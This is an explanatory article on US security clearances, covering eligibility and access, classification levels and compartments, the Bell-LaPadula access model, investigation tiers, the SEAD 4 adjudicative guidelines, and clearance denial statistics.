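# Security clearances, nuclear personnel reliability programs and continuous vetting

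## What a security clearance is and what it is meant to prevent

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person may be trusted with secret information up to a given level. Several million people in the United States hold one, including soldiers, civil servants and employees of government contractors. Officials grant a clearance after a background investigation, and they can withdraw it later.

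Clearances exist because some jobs allow one person to do great harm. An intelligence analyst can copy the names of foreign informants and sell them. A network administrator can read or delete almost everything on the machines they manage. The crew of a missile silo handles weapons that could kill millions of people. Examinations and references show fairly well whether a candidate can do such a job, but they are little help in predicting what the candidate will do with the position. Governments try to find that out by vetting, which means checking the background and conduct of people in positions of trust.

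According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the clearance process helps ensure that the federal workforce is trustworthy and helps prevent unauthorized disclosure of classified information. Such disclosure includes spying for a foreign government, leaking to a newspaper and accidentally leaving classified papers in a public place. Other dangers include sabotage and the misuse of weapons, which are the main concerns with people who work with nuclear weapons.

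### Skill, reliability and loyalty

Someone deciding whether to admit a person to such a post can judge three things. Skill is the ability to do the work. Reliability is the disposition to do it properly day after day, which takes honesty, care, sobriety and steadiness under strain. Loyalty concerns whose interests the person means to serve. A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. A loyal officer with a drinking problem may leave a laptop on a train. A calm, punctual engineer with excellent reviews may be spying for another government, and the habits that earned those reviews also help with the spying.

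The evidence for skill, reliability and loyalty also differs. An employer can test skill quickly. Unreliability tends to leave traces, such as arrests, unpaid debts, dismissals and the recollections of former colleagues. Disloyalty leaves far fewer, because a disloyal person has reason to hide it. Investigators therefore look for circumstances that might compromise someone's loyalty, such as money from abroad, close relatives under a hostile government, or a secret that could be used for blackmail.

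In the American system, a clearance decision assesses a person's reliability and loyalty, while the employer judges competence. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which the Defense Department uses to certify and monitor people who work with nuclear weapons, concentrates on reliability, including health and emotional stability, but also requires proficiency at the nuclear task. Continuous vetting uses automated record checks throughout a person's period of eligibility to assess the same qualities as the original clearance. In practice it should detect unreliability more readily than disloyalty, because databases contain criminal and financial records but not people's intentions.

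The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task, each with enough skill to recognize a wrong act by the other. Unlike a security clearance, it doesn't depend on judging anyone's motives.

American law generally avoids treating clearance decisions as tests of loyalty. Under Executive Order 10865 of 1960, which covers employees of contractors, a refusal is a decision about the national interest and expressly not a finding that the applicant is disloyal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a laborer refused a clearance at a Trident submarine facility, the Supreme Court described the decision as an attempt to predict whether a person might compromise sensitive information, under pressure or for other reasons, rather than a judgment on character. The government can therefore refuse an applicant whose patriotism is not in question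 because of where their parents live, without showing that the applicant has done anything wrong or ever would.

### Insiders, eligibility and access

An insider is anyone with authorized access who could misuse it, deliberately or carelessly. An insider can also be software that runs under its own credentials. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since every cleared employee is an insider. Locked doors don't protect against insiders, because they have the keys.

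Eligibility is the formal finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). It is what people usually mean by "holding a clearance". In adjudication, an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant, deny or revoke eligibility by applying a common set of written guidelines to the investigation file.

Access is permission to see particular information. It requires eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that the person's job requires that information. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle its holder to browse Top Secret files.

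Eligibility is also separate from permission to work for the government at all, so someone can be found suitable for a job and still be denied eligibility. *What are the steps in the vetting process*, a page by the Office of Personnel Management, the civil service's personnel agency, distinguishes whether a person is suitable or fit for the job, whether they may see classified information or occupy a sensitive position, and whether they may have an identity card that gives access to government buildings and computers. A sensitive position is one whose holder could damage national security, and it need not involve classified documents.

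### From sponsorship to departure

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own; an agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor them. A defense contractor hiring an engineer for a classified project, for example, first makes her a conditional offer. She then gives her fingerprints and completes a questionnaire that, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, covers the places she has lived, her past jobs, her foreign travel and her close associates. Officials at most of the agencies GAO examined said applicants usually need three to ten days for this. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that each case rejected because of mistakes is delayed by 12.5 days on average.

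Investigators then check her answers against records and other people's accounts, and ask her about any gaps. They investigate more thoroughly for positions that require more trust. According to the council, investigations from April to June 2026 took an average of 57 days for the tier that includes Secret clearances and 82 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. These averages include every case. Before that quarter, the council left out the slowest tenth, which made the process look faster than it was.

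A new employee may well start work before officials reach a final decision on her vetting. About 80 percent of workers who go through federal vetting do, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though that estimate rests on partial data that agencies report individually and covers many jobs that involve no secrets. Starting work does not entitle her to see classified material. For that she would need an interim clearance, a temporary eligibility that officials can grant before the full investigation ends.

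Once an adjudicator has decided in her favor, the engineer signs the nondisclosure agreement, a security officer briefs her on her duties, and she receives access to what the project requires. Monitoring begins at that point. For decades agencies repeated the background check every several years (periodic reinvestigation). At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal investigations, stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and it now enrolls people in continuous vetting instead. The engineer must also report certain events herself, including foreign travel.

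If a clearance holder moves to another agency, officials there can accept the earlier decision without a new investigation, which the government calls reciprocity or, more recently, transfer of trust. When she leaves classified work altogether, a security officer debriefs her and her access ends that day. Her eligibility can remain on record for some time, and the nondisclosure agreement still binds her. GAO notes that under the current reforms, anyone who has been away from government for more than five years must repeat initial vetting.

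### Who runs the system

Authority over clearances starts with the President. In *Egan* the Supreme Court traced the power to classify information, and to decide who may see it, mainly to the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. Presidents have used that power through executive orders, which bind the agencies without a vote in Congress. Three of them frame the system today:

- Executive Order 12968 (1995) contains the standards for eligibility and the conditions for access.
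- Executive Order 13467 (2008) assigns responsibility for vetting among senior officials.
- Executive Order 13526 (2009) governs the classification of information, including the three levels.

Executive Order 13467 also created the Performance Accountability Council, which answers to the President and is led by four officials. The chair is the deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, serves as Security Executive Agent and is responsible for policy on investigations, polygraph tests and adjudications involving classified information or sensitive positions at every agency. The director of the Office of Personnel Management has the equivalent role for suitability and identity cards. The fourth is the under secretary for intelligence and security at the Defense Department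 (also called the Department of War since 2025), who oversees DCSA.

Jay Clayton was director of national intelligence in late November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton was about to take temporary charge of the White House's cybersecurity office, in addition to existing duties on intelligence and AI. The director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), oversees vetting day to day. Its teams assess about 30 agencies or parts of agencies a year by reading manuals and case files and interviewing the people who handle clearances.

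DCSA conducts about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO, and makes 85 percent of national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). About two dozen other agencies also run investigations, including the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, and more than 100 departments and agencies take some part in the process.

The Office of Personnel Management used to be responsible for most investigations. In 2015 intruders broke into its computers and compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to GAO. A vetting file is valuable to a thief because it collects in one place the weaknesses that investigators looked for. An executive order moved the investigations to the Defense Department in 2019.

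Other countries run similar schemes. In Britain, a central government service called United Kingdom Security Vetting checks people at several levels. The most thorough, Developed Vetting, is for people who need regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. Canada and Australia also grade their clearances and investigate people more deeply for higher levels.

### How many people hold clearances

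The newest official total for the whole government, from GAO, is about 5.4 million people on 1 October 2022. Some 5 million of them were in the Defense Department or worked for its contractors. The total includes people eligible only for sensitive positions, and GAO does not say how many had access to classified information.

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) has the most recent exact government-wide figures for the split between eligibility and access, as of 1 October 2019.

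| | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible and in access | 1,697,798 | 1,251,958 | 2,949,756 |
| Eligible, not in access | 1,162,079 | 132,102 | 1,294,181 |
| All eligible | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

About three in ten eligible people therefore had no access. Nearly all of them had Confidential or Secret eligibility. Four in ten people at those levels had no access, compared with fewer than one in ten with Top Secret eligibility. According to ODNI, agencies clear some people, such as those who support the military, in case they need classified information at short notice, and withhold access until they do. Others once needed it and no longer do, but still hold sensitive posts. At least 1.03 million of the eligible people were contractors. Almost half of those contractors had Top Secret eligibility, compared with about a quarter of government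 employees and service members.

More recent figures exist for the Defense Department alone. The Performance Accountability Council publishes a chart of eligibility and access there, but the chart does not give exact numbers. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, estimates from the chart that about 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal year 2026. Of these, between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access to classified information and more than 3 million did not. The chart still counts some people who have left but whose eligibility has not lapsed, and it omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency.

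Agencies also report such numbers badly. GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population from seven agencies, all for one quarter of 2024, and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete. ODNI's reporting form has two fields for the same headcount, and five of the seven agencies entered different numbers in them. ODNI compiled the 2019 figures from three databases of clearance records and removed the duplicates, so GAO's findings do not directly cast doubt on them.

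## How levels, compartments and need-to-know limit what a cleared person can reach

Millions of people have access to American classified information, and the system is supposed to limit each of them to a small part of it. Every classified document has a label showing its level and any compartments it belongs to. Compartments are restricted categories open only to people specially admitted to them. A guard or a computer can check a label, but need-to-know is harder to check because someone has to judge whether a person's job requires a particular document.

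### Levels

An official who classifies a document chooses the level by estimating how much harm its disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) defines the three levels accordingly:

- Confidential, if officials could reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security
- Secret, if they could expect serious damage
- Top Secret, if they could expect exceptionally grave damage

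The official must be able to identify or describe the damage and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt. The order gives no examples of each kind of damage, but President Nixon's 1972 order did. According to a CIA summary of *Executive Order 11652*, disclosing Top Secret information might lead to armed hostilities against the United States or its allies, compromise vital defense plans or reveal sensitive intelligence operations. Disclosing Secret information might significantly impair a program directly related to national security.

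Levels limit access only coarsely because they don't depend on subject matter. A file on submarine propulsion and a file on an informant in a foreign ministry can both be Top Secret, though hardly anyone needs to see both.

### Compartments, special programs and nuclear clearances

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a review for the Naval Research Laboratory, explains that information is divided further because a secret is easier to control when fewer people know it. Some documents also carry restrictions called caveats, which depend on facts about the reader or the author. For example, one caveat limits a document to US citizens, and another requires the originator's approval before anyone passes it on.

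The best-known compartments hold Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), intelligence that could expose sources, methods or analysis. One covers intercepted communications and another satellite collection. To join such a compartment, a person must have suitable eligibility and a job that requires the material, attend a briefing and sign a further nondisclosure agreement. A Secret document can also be SCI, so SCI is not a fourth level above Top Secret.

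A Special Access Program protects a specific class of information with more safeguards than are normally required at the same classification level. Under Executive Order 13526, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or their principal deputies can create one, unless the President authorizes someone else. They must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal eligibility criteria would not protect it, unless a statute requires the program. They must also keep the number of programs to a minimum and review each one every year. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises classification, but in extraordinarily sensitive cases an agency head can limit the office's access to its director.

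Nuclear weapons information is protected under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is "Restricted Data" from the start, without any official deciding to classify it. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for this work. A Q clearance requires the same depth of investigation as Top Secret, and an L clearance requires the same depth as Secret. However, someone with an L clearance can see ordinary Secret information but only Confidential Restricted Data, so access to a Secret document on warhead design requires a Q.

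### The rule for comparing labels

In the early 1970s the Air Force paid for research on computers that people with different clearances could safely share. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the research organization MITRE, expressed the rules for paper documents mathematically.

A label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of zero or more compartments. The label (L1, C1) dominates (L2, C2) only if L1 is at least as high as L2 and C1 contains every compartment in C2. Under the rule against reading up, a user can read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's.

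Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if labels never change and the system grants new access only if that access passes this test. The proof is by induction. If no one has improper access now, and the next step adds only proper access, no one has improper access afterwards. The result still holds if officials raise clearances or lower classifications while the system is running, because access that passed the test before will still pass it.

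Bell and LaPadula pointed out that the reading rule would still let a user with a Top Secret clearance add Top Secret text to a Secret file, where people with Secret clearances could read it. Their second volume, later in 1973, prevented this with a rule against writing down to a lower level. In the version Landwehr gives, each user works at a current label, which can be lower than their clearance. The user can edit a document only if its label equals the current one, and can add text without reading the document only if its label dominates the current one. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance can therefore log in at Secret to write a Secret memo, but can't open Top Secret files in the same session.

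The rule restricts writing even by people the government already trusts, because they work through software. They usually didn't write the programs they use to display documents, and whoever did could have made those programs copy everything they display. An AI agent working under its user's clearance can also copy what it displays.

For example, Ana and Ben use a system that has two compartments, NUCLEAR and SIGNALS, and holds three documents. Ana's label is (Top Secret, {NUCLEAR}), and Ben's is (Secret, {NUCLEAR, SIGNALS}). Both are working at their full clearance.

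| | Maintenance schedule (Secret, {NUCLEAR}) | Warhead study (Top Secret, {NUCLEAR}) | Intercept report (Secret, {SIGNALS}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read only | Read and edit | No access |
| Ben | Read only | No access | Read only |

Ana can't open the intercept report because she isn't in SIGNALS, even though her level is higher than the report's. Ben is in the right compartment for the warhead study, but his level is too low. Neither document's label dominates the other's, since each has a compartment that the other lacks. The same is true of Ana and Ben: she has the higher level and he has more compartments, so neither can see everything the other can.

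Ben can't edit anything at his full label, because none of the documents is in both of his compartments. If he logs in at (Secret, {NUCLEAR}) instead, he can edit the maintenance schedule. He can also add text to the warhead study, but he can't read it. If a third person writes a report that draws on both the warhead study and the intercept report, its label has to dominate both of theirs. That makes it (Top Secret, {NUCLEAR, SIGNALS}), so neither Ana nor Ben can read it.

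Landwehr's main objection to the model is that it forbids many harmless operations. Someone who removes the sensitive paragraphs from a Top Secret paper and files the rest as Secret is writing down, even if the result is safe. Real systems need exceptions, and Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted "trusted subjects" that had been shown not to cause the leaks the rule was meant to prevent. Landwehr notes that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve that trust.

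### Need-to-know is a judgment

Bell and LaPadula call their compartments "needs-to-know categories", which blurs the distinction between a compartment and one person's need to know. A compartment records a need that officials have identified in advance for a whole group of people. The labels in the example let Ana read every Top Secret document in NUCLEAR, even studies of warheads she has never worked on, which her job gives her no reason to read.

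The model represents finer permissions in a table called the access matrix, which lists what each user may do with each file. But Bell and LaPadula point out that their proof holds whatever the table contains. A system could give every user access to every document within the user's label and still meet their definition of secure.

The rules on who decides need-to-know have become vaguer. Executive Order 12968, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995), assigned the decision to "an authorized holder" of the information. It also distinguished need-to-know from "need for access" to a whole level, which an agency decides when it sponsors someone for a clearance. Executive Order 13526 refers only to a determination "within the executive branch" that the person needs specific information for a lawful and authorized government function. The National Institute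 of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both versions in its glossary entry *need-to-know*.

The person holding a paper document usually decides who else can see it. When a colleague asks for a report, the holder checks the colleague's clearance, asks why they need it, and hands it over or refuses. Rank alone isn't a reason to agree. Landwehr describes these restrictions as "imprecise but important", and they depend on the holder knowing something about the colleague's work.

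On a network, the owner of a folder or website often decides who needs to know long before anyone opens a particular document. The owner gives a group access, which also covers files added later and people who join the group later. No one asks members why they need a document when they open it.

The order also allows exceptions. An agency can waive need-to-know, but not eligibility, for historians, former presidents and vice presidents, and former senior officials appointed by a president, if it finds in writing that access is consistent with national security. In an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for access.

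### Why need-to-know has eroded

A weakness of need-to-know has always been that the holder of a document has to guess who else could use it. In early 2000 CIA officers knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. The FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001, and he was one of the hijackers on September 11. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged over-classification and excessive compartmentation between agencies, and it recommended incentives for sharing information.

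Executive Order 13526 reflects that change of priorities by telling agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, and to use common computer standards that make it easier to find. It also lets an agency pass on another agency's document without asking, unless the originator has marked the document to require permission. Documents older than the order still follow the previous default, under which the receiving agency needs the originator's consent. Need-to-know remains a condition in every case, and agencies must still have procedures to prevent unnecessary access.

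Networks made sharing on this scale possible. The Defense Department runs two large networks, SIPRNet for Secret information and JWICS for Top Secret and SCI. In 1981 Landwehr described the danger as the browsing problem, in which a user may be able to look through everything at or below their clearance unnoticed unless the computer enforces strict need-to-know controls. Searching every paper in a safe would be much harder to hide. Electronic copying is also faster and less conspicuous, as Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, showed in 2010 by taking some 250,000 State Department cables from SIPRNet.

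Browsing also lets users combine documents. Landwehr's example is a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified alone, but together they might be Top Secret. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify such compilations, but no label prevents a user from assembling one with a search engine.

In October 2011 President Obama signed an order on the security of classified networks. It required agencies to name a senior official responsible for classified information and sharing, as Defense Daily reported, and to set up programs to detect and prevent insider threats. These measures address misuse by people already on the network but do not reduce the material those people can reach, which depends on how carefully file owners set permissions.

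System administrators are harder to limit because they have to back up, move and repair files, so they can often open documents whose contents are unrelated to their work. They resemble Bell's trusted subjects, which are exempt from the ordinary controls because the system could not run otherwise. Few administrators have a need-to-know for those contents, but Executive Order 13526 defines access as the "ability or opportunity" to learn classified information, so an administrator who could open a file has access to it even without opening it.

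The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce this exposure after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, leaked its documents in 2013. That August its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent, mainly through automation. Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the technology to monitor them. The problem also exists outside the NSA. Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit.

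### Over-classification

Over-classification means classifying information at too high a level, or when it doesn't need protection at all. It weakens need-to-know because agencies have to clear more people and give them wider access so that they can do ordinary work, and because people who see the Secret stamp on trivial documents every day have less reason to take it seriously. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified".

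The written rules discourage overclassification. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt that it needs classifying, and they may not classify anything to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorized access can challenge a classification that seems wrong. But relatively few classification decisions involve a fresh judgment about damage. An official with special authority makes an original decision, and other employees make derivative decisions when they carry that classification over into new documents, often using a written guide. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one (Harper, 2026, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

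An error in a classification guide can therefore spread to many documents. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Eight were deficient. Two did not list the classification level for each item of information, and three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. The sample is too small to describe the whole government, and the reviewers checked whether the guides met the formal requirements, not whether the information deserved protection. Still, the office told the President that over-classification was a longstanding systemic issue that put national security at risk.

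No one knows how large the problem is. The most recent figures for the whole government are from 2017, because the Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing the counts after finding that agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to use. Harper, who argues for greater openness, wants Congress to require audits and to write the standards for classification into law, as a bipartisan commission recommended in 1997. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, but the executive branch still sets most of the rules. Meanwhile, the volume of classified material is growing. The Defense Department was introducing a new system in November 2026 to help manage its classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

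## How investigators and adjudicators judge loyalty and reliability

Clearance decisions matter because cleared people often have broad access. Investigators gather the facts but do not recommend a decision, and the adjudicators who decide usually do not meet the applicant.

### The investigation

Most people seeking a clearance start by disclosing information about themselves on Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers homes, jobs, travel, relatives and friends abroad, arrests, drug use, heavy drinking, some psychiatric treatment, unpaid debts, and links to groups that use violence for political ends. Many questions go back seven or ten years, and a few cover the applicant's whole life. Investigators use the answers as a list of things to check, and knowingly giving a false one is a federal crime.

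The government is slowly replacing the SF-86. According to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024), the Office of Management and Budget approved the new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire in November 2023. It merges the SF-86 with the forms for jobs that involve no secrets. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that officials also changed the questions on mental health, marijuana and foreign connections. In April 2026 DCSA began using the new form for clearance holders who have to update their answers, which contractors must do every five years under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). The agency had collected only a few hundred completed forms by the end of June, and the Performance Accountability Council does not expect the form to cover all vetting until September 2027.

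Investigators compare the applicant's answers with FBI fingerprint files, court and police records, credit reports, and the records of schools and employers. For a Secret clearance, they do most of this by computer or mail and interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. For Top Secret, an investigator always interviews the applicant and also speaks to supervisors, colleagues and neighbors. Applicants tend to list people who like them, so investigators ask those people who else knows the applicant.

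Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also require a polygraph test, which records signs of stress such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Scientists dispute its accuracy. An agency can't refuse a clearance solely because an examiner thinks the chart shows deception, but it can act on what the person admits during the test.

Since 2012 the government has sorted investigations into five tiers by how much trust a position requires. According to GAO, current reforms are reducing these to three. "Public trust" jobs involve responsibilities such as handling tax records or benefit payments, but not necessarily access to secrets.

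| New tier | Replaces | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Low-risk jobs and identity cards |
| Moderate | Tiers 2 and 3 | Moderate-risk public trust jobs; Confidential, Secret and L clearances |
| High | Tiers 4 and 5 | High-risk public trust jobs; Top Secret and Q clearances; access to SCI |

An accountant who moves from a moderate-risk public trust job to one that needs a Secret clearance should therefore already have had the right investigation, but an adjudicator still has to decide whether they are eligible. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency to offer investigations under the new standards. The rest are due to follow by the end of September 2027.

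Software already handles some of the simpler adjudications. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used a service called eVetting, which saves them from reviewing such cases by hand. DCSA also wants to use AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an agency official described having AI make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human.

### The thirteen guidelines

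Adjudicators at every agency apply the same directive, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Its 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, each describe a concern and list facts that could disqualify a person and facts that could mitigate the concern.

| Subject | Guidelines | Example of a concern | Example of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
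| Allegiance and outside ties | A Allegiance to the United States, B Foreign Influence, C Foreign Preference, L Outside Activities | A relative abroad through whom a foreign government could apply pressure | The two are rarely in touch |
| Conduct and honesty | D Sexual Behavior, E Personal Conduct, J Criminal Conduct | Leaving an arrest off the questionnaire | The applicant corrects the omission before anyone raises it |
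| Money | F Financial Considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source | A layoff caused the debts and the applicant has dealt with them responsibly |
| Substances and health | G Alcohol Consumption, H Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse, I Psychological Conditions | An arrest for drunk driving | The applicant has completed treatment and drinks less or not at all |
| Handling of information | K Handling Protected Information, M Use of Information Technology | Opening files without a need-to-know | Poor training caused the mistake |

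Under the directive, there is no positive test for allegiance. Adjudicators can look only for signs of its absence, such as support for espionage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who use force or illegal means to influence the government. Foreign influence is a much broader category, and the applicant may have done nothing to cause it. Adjudicators consider the country, the closeness of the relationship, and whether the applicant's ties to the United States are strong enough to settle any conflict in its favor. Holding a second citizenship isn't disqualifying by itself, but concealing a foreign passport may be.

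Honesty carries special weight because the investigation depends on what applicants volunteer. Someone who refuses to answer an investigator's lawful questions will normally be found ineligible for that reason alone. Lying about an old offense can hurt an applicant more than the offense itself, because the offense matters less with time, while the lie is recent and was told to the people doing the vetting. Guideline E also lets adjudicators add together problems that would be too minor to disqualify someone under any other guideline.

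Congress has limited adjudicators' discretion over drugs. Under the Bond Amendment of 2008, no agency may clear a current unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict, and no official can waive the ban. The ban covers marijuana users even in states that have legalized the drug. ClearanceJobs found that drug cases in 2025 usually involved someone who had hidden their use or who planned to continue because state law allowed it. The amendment also bars people from SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data if they have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, left the military under dishonorable conditions, or been declared mentally incompetent by a court or agency. Agencies can waive those bars in deserving cases.

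An adjudicator can raise a psychological concern without a diagnosis, based on behavior such as violence or chronic lying, but can't hold counseling alone against anyone. Under Guideline K, reading files outside one's need-to-know is a security concern even if the reader never shares anything from them.

### The whole person and the rule on doubt

Adjudicators don't simply count the concerns. Under what the directive calls the whole-person concept, they consider everything reliable in the file, favorable and unfavorable, and reach an overall judgment. Nine factors guide them:

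- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances, including whether the person took part knowingly
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether it exposes them to pressure
- how likely it is to happen again

For a 40-year-old, a theft at 18 will usually matter less than a smaller theft last year. If the person already holds a clearance, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem themselves and told the truth about it.

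The standard for the final judgment favors the government. Eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with national security, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". The reasoning is that wrongly clearing a spy can do more harm than wrongly refusing an engineer. The engineer loses a job and her employer has to find someone else, but a spy's access may lead to the deaths of informants.

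The directive does not define doubt. Read literally, the rule would exclude nearly everyone, because most people have had a debt, a foreign friend or a lapse in judgment by middle age. The mitigating conditions prevent this by giving adjudicators grounds to treat a doubt as settled. Adjudicators must still judge how much remaining doubt justifies a refusal, and two careful adjudicators could judge the same file differently.

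Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, regular financial statements or counseling. When serious problems remain, senior officials can grant a waiver if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern.

### A decision on debt

When DCSA plans to deny a contractor's employee a clearance, it sends a statement of reasons listing the concerns. The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which publishes its decisions without naming the applicant. According to Jones's *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, the employee has 20 days to respond. The government needs only "substantial evidence" for the facts in its statement, which is less than a balance of probabilities. The employee then has to persuade the judge that the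 concerns have been mitigated.

Hess (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 11-10366*, ruled on an applicant with delinquent accounts. The steps were:

1. **Concern.** The case arose under Guideline F. Unpaid debts can point to poor self-control or a disregard for obligations, and someone who badly needs money has a reason to sell secrets. The government did not have to show that he had ever mishandled any.
2. **Mitigation.** The judge found that circumstances largely beyond his control had caused the trouble. In the current guidelines that is only half of a mitigating condition, since the person must also have acted responsibly. He had, however, resolved every delinquent account.
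3. **Outcome.** The judge found that he had mitigated the concern and granted him eligibility.

Resolving the debts matters so much because most of the mitigating conditions for financial problems have two parts. *Debt Consolidation, Payment Plans, and Bankruptcy*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, counts five out of seven. It also cites a 2025 decision in which a judge held that a "meaningful track record" of repayment has to include debts the applicant has actually reduced, so a promise to pay is not enough. Judges vary more in the evidence they accept for the cause of the debts. In one case the judge accepted the applicant's own account of unemployment and an absent co-parent, while in another the applicant needed a Navy pay record to prove the cause.

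Two decisions from 2026 show that debt alone doesn't decide a case. Borgstrom (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00145*, granted eligibility in May to an applicant with delinquent student loans. Ross (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01161*, denied it to another applicant in June because he had not mitigated his financial problems. Neither applicant had a lawyer. The second had submitted his questionnaire more than two years before the decision.

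### How often adjudicators refuse

No official source gives a single denial rate for the whole government. The closest figure covers the Defense Department. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* cites a DCSA report that the department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 percent. The rate for clearances alone may differ, because the caseload included decisions on jobs and identity cards. ClearanceJobs published a higher count from a Freedom of Information Act request, an average of about 5,657 denials and revocations a year from 2016 to 2019, which would still be under 1 percent of a caseload the size of 2021's.

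Some intelligence agencies refuse far more people. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the last edition to include rates for named agencies. In the table, denials are refusals of initial eligibility, and revocations result from periodic reinvestigations.

| Agency | Denials | Revocations |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
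| NSA | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

An agency's clearance denial rate is a poor measure of how strict its standards are or how many unsuitable people it keeps out. The CIA's denial rate was 85 times the FBI's, but ODNI explained that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant during an earlier review of suitability for the job, and do not count that as a clearance denial. Other cases end because an applicant withdraws or an employer no longer needs the person. People who expect to fail may never apply.

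Jones reports an official count of 486 contractors who were refused clearances in 2017, all of whom had earlier received an interim decision. Some of the refusals involved several guidelines.

| Guideline | Denials citing it |
|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 |
| Personal conduct | 102 |
| Drugs | 66 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |
| Foreign preference | 23 |
| Alcohol | 21 |
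| Sexual behavior | 3 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 |

Nearly four in five of the refusals involved money, and none cited allegiance. Disloyalty leaves little evidence, so adjudicators who set out to judge both loyalty and reliability mostly refuse people for unreliability.

Applicants who contest a denial sometimes win. According to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022), DOHA reviewed 462 denials in 2021 and granted eligibility in 127, just over a quarter.

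Psychological conditions alone almost never lead to the denial or revocation of a clearance. A DCSA fact sheet (2024) covers about 7.7 million cases, from 2013 through 2023 according to the Military Health System's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024). Of these, 142,336 involved a psychological condition, and 178 of those, about one in 800, ended in denial or revocation on that ground alone. Another 1,165 people were denied or lost eligibility because of a psychological concern combined with others. DCSA says none of them were denied or lost eligibility merely for seeking care, and that the usual reasons were refusing needed treatment or ignoring medical advice.

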